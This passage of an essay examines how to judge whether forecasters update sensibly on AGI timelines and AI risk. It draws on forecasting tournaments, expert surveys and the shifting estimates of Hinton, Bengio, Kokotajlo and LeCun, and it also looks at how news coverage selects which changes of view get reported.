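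An ordinary calibration test can miss bad updating. Someone who remembers only the latest piece of news can still be well calibrated if she interprets it correctly, but her probabilities will jump around far too much. The movement test can also miss bad updating, because people who ignore the news altogether show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass until the outcome is known.

The test doesn't work on an expected date for AGI either, because this average could rationally swing by decades if the person thinks AGI might take centuries. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected dates can't be judged without knowing how widely the person's probabilities are spread.

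### What accurate forecasters do

The best evidence about good updating comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants who forecast without seeing one another's answers, and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability given to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and a wrong forecast made with 100% confidence scores 2.

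On questions set aside to check the pattern, people who made small, frequent changes scored about half a standard deviation better than average, while those who made large, infrequent changes scored about half a standard deviation worse. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. In a separate analysis of people working in teams, superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. Participants who often re-entered the same number tended to do slightly worse.

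Smaller changes don't necessarily make people more accurate. Forecasters who made small changes had mostly started with better forecasts and had less to correct, while those who made frequent changes improved as a question went on. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with changes 20–30% larger, accuracy improved by only 0.3%. Someone who starts from a badly wrong estimate needs a large change. If Hinton's or Bengio's old timeline was far too long, a series of small changes would have kept them wrong for longer.

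Half of the tournament's questions also closed within 81 days, which gave participants a kind of practice that nobody gets with AI risk.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters of political events and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI researchers do the same, they will overreact to an ordinary product launch and underreact to a result like GPT-3.

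### Surveys, a tournament and a panel

Groups of experts have also changed their forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, which Grace led, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That change may have needed little evidence. Suppose the typical respondent to the earlier survey gave such machines a 38% chance of arriving by 2047. Raising that to 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 1.6, which the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 could easily supply. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but slight evidence can move a very distant median a long way.

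Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on public sites and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. They regard agreement among independent methods as a stronger signal than any single method. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because the people who use them see the same new AI models and read one another's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some scores for forecasting accuracy. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as settled, including some on AI test scores. Across all 38, the two groups did about equally well, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

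Superforecasters and specialists both apparently did badly at forecasting AI progress. Longterm Wiki, a weak source that relies on machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. If those figures are right, both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off. One wrong belief about the general speed of progress would produce all of these misses, so they don't count as fully separate mistakes. They also provide little evidence for or against the superforecasters' reasons for expecting people to survive powerful AI.

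Experts seem to have kept making the same mistake. The institute has since set up a standing panel, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same panel has long timelines for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the date by which an expert with those views gives it even odds is later than 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, because AGI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the panel could be too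 pessimistic about tests and still be right about AGI.

### Is AGI always 25 years away?

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes earlier polls that don't fit very well with the old complaint that experts always expect AGI in 15 to 25 years. The paper itself repeats a version of the complaint, with predictions clustering around 25 years. If the complaint were right, shorter timelines would be a habit of the field and not a response to evidence.

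In a 1973 report of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 17% of the answers were at 20 years and 44% at 50 years or more. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, another 41% said never, and only 7% said within 25 years. Later polls asked for a date with a 50% chance:

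| People asked | Year asked | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants, on passing the Turing test | 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Participants at a conference on machine intelligence | 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Four groups polled by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The distance ranges from 24 to 39 years with no steady pattern. Some of that variation comes from asking different people about different milestones. Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited replied, for example, and many had attended conferences on AGI. The polls show that experts haven't always given the same answer, but they don't show that the latest answer is better than the earlier ones.

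### Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and LeCun

The size of Hinton's change of view is defensible. In 2015 he expected AI no sooner than 2070, and in March 2023 he thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. If the first remark left a 5% chance of such AI by 2043 and the second implied 60%, the change requires a Bayes factor of about 29. Four results over those eight years, each 2.3 times as probable if AI was coming soon as if it was not, would have been enough, and AlphaGo, GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 are reasonable candidates. The speed of the change is harder to defend, because Hinton says he switched suddenly and three of the four results were available before 2023.

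His risk estimates can't be tested in this way. He has repeatedly given a range of 10–20% since 2024, but an estimate could rise from 11% to 19% within that range, which would take a Bayes factor of about 1.9.

Bengio's change looks too large. His old range for human-level AI was 20 to 100 years and his new one was 5 to 20. If each was a 90% interval with equal tails, his probability of such AI within 20 years rose from 5% to 95%, a Bayes factor of 361. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a few months of thought can hardly have provided evidence that strong. Even if he gave a 20% chance to a date before the old range and a 10% chance to a date after the new one, the factor is 36. Either the old range was too late given what he already knew or the new one was too narrow, and probably both. The calculation is rough because the old range is his recollection. He has published no series of probabilities of disaster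 to test.

Kokotajlo has left the best record, but it is still hard to judge his calibration from it. His dates moved later in December 2025, then earlier in April and August 2026. Forecasters who accept evidence too slowly tend to keep moving in the same direction, so the reversal counts slightly in his favour, but reversing within four months could also mean that he was reacting to noise. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a forecaster should expect their estimate to swing from 20% to 30% and back ten times with a probability of less than 0.5%. Two changes of direction would not be unusual. The movement test requires the probability of one fixed event by one fixed date in every update, but Kokotajlo's project changed its milestone in 2025 and its assumption about government slowdowns in 2026.

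LeCun has said almost nothing that can be used to test his calibration. If he puts the risk at one in 100 million, the figure Tegmark attached to his asteroid comparison, he should think there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that his estimate will ever reach 1%. He has never claimed to be that sure of his future opinions. He can't fail the movement test, because he hasn't changed his view. His 2022 forecast about an object on a moving table failed, but it concerned what language models could learn, not how dangerous they are.

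### Reversals make news

A scientist repeating the same view isn't newsworthy, so newspapers report a very unrepresentative selection of changes, which can make sensible people look foolish.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each put the risk at 5%, and each studies a different piece of evidence. 250 of them find alarming evidence and rise to 20%. The other 750 find that the danger they were studying isn't real and drop to zero. The average is still 5%, so as a group they have updated perfectly. But a journalist who interviews only the 250 will find that every one of them quadrupled their estimate. Those 250 would also fail the movement test, because each has a movement of 0.0225 while their uncertainty has risen by 0.1125. Average movement matches the average fall in uncertainty only when the other 750 are included.

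The timing of interviews causes a similar problem. Reporters call Hinton after a break-in or a new model, when his estimate is most likely to be high, so the record may miss times when it drifted down. Augenblick and Rabin show that it doesn't matter when people choose to disclose their beliefs, provided the final outcome is known and included. There is no final outcome to include for extinction, so gaps in the record can bias the test.

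People who took an extreme position early and proved to be on the right side also get more attention. Suppose a well-calibrated group gives ten events a 90% chance each, one bold forecaster gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. The bold forecaster was closer to the truth nine times out of ten and can point to all the times the others had to catch up. But the bold forecaster's average Brier score is 0.196, worse than the group's 0.180, because the one confident mistake worsens the score more than the nine small successes improve it. People who expected rapid progress in AI before 2020 deserve credit, but judging how much requires a list that includes their failed predictions.
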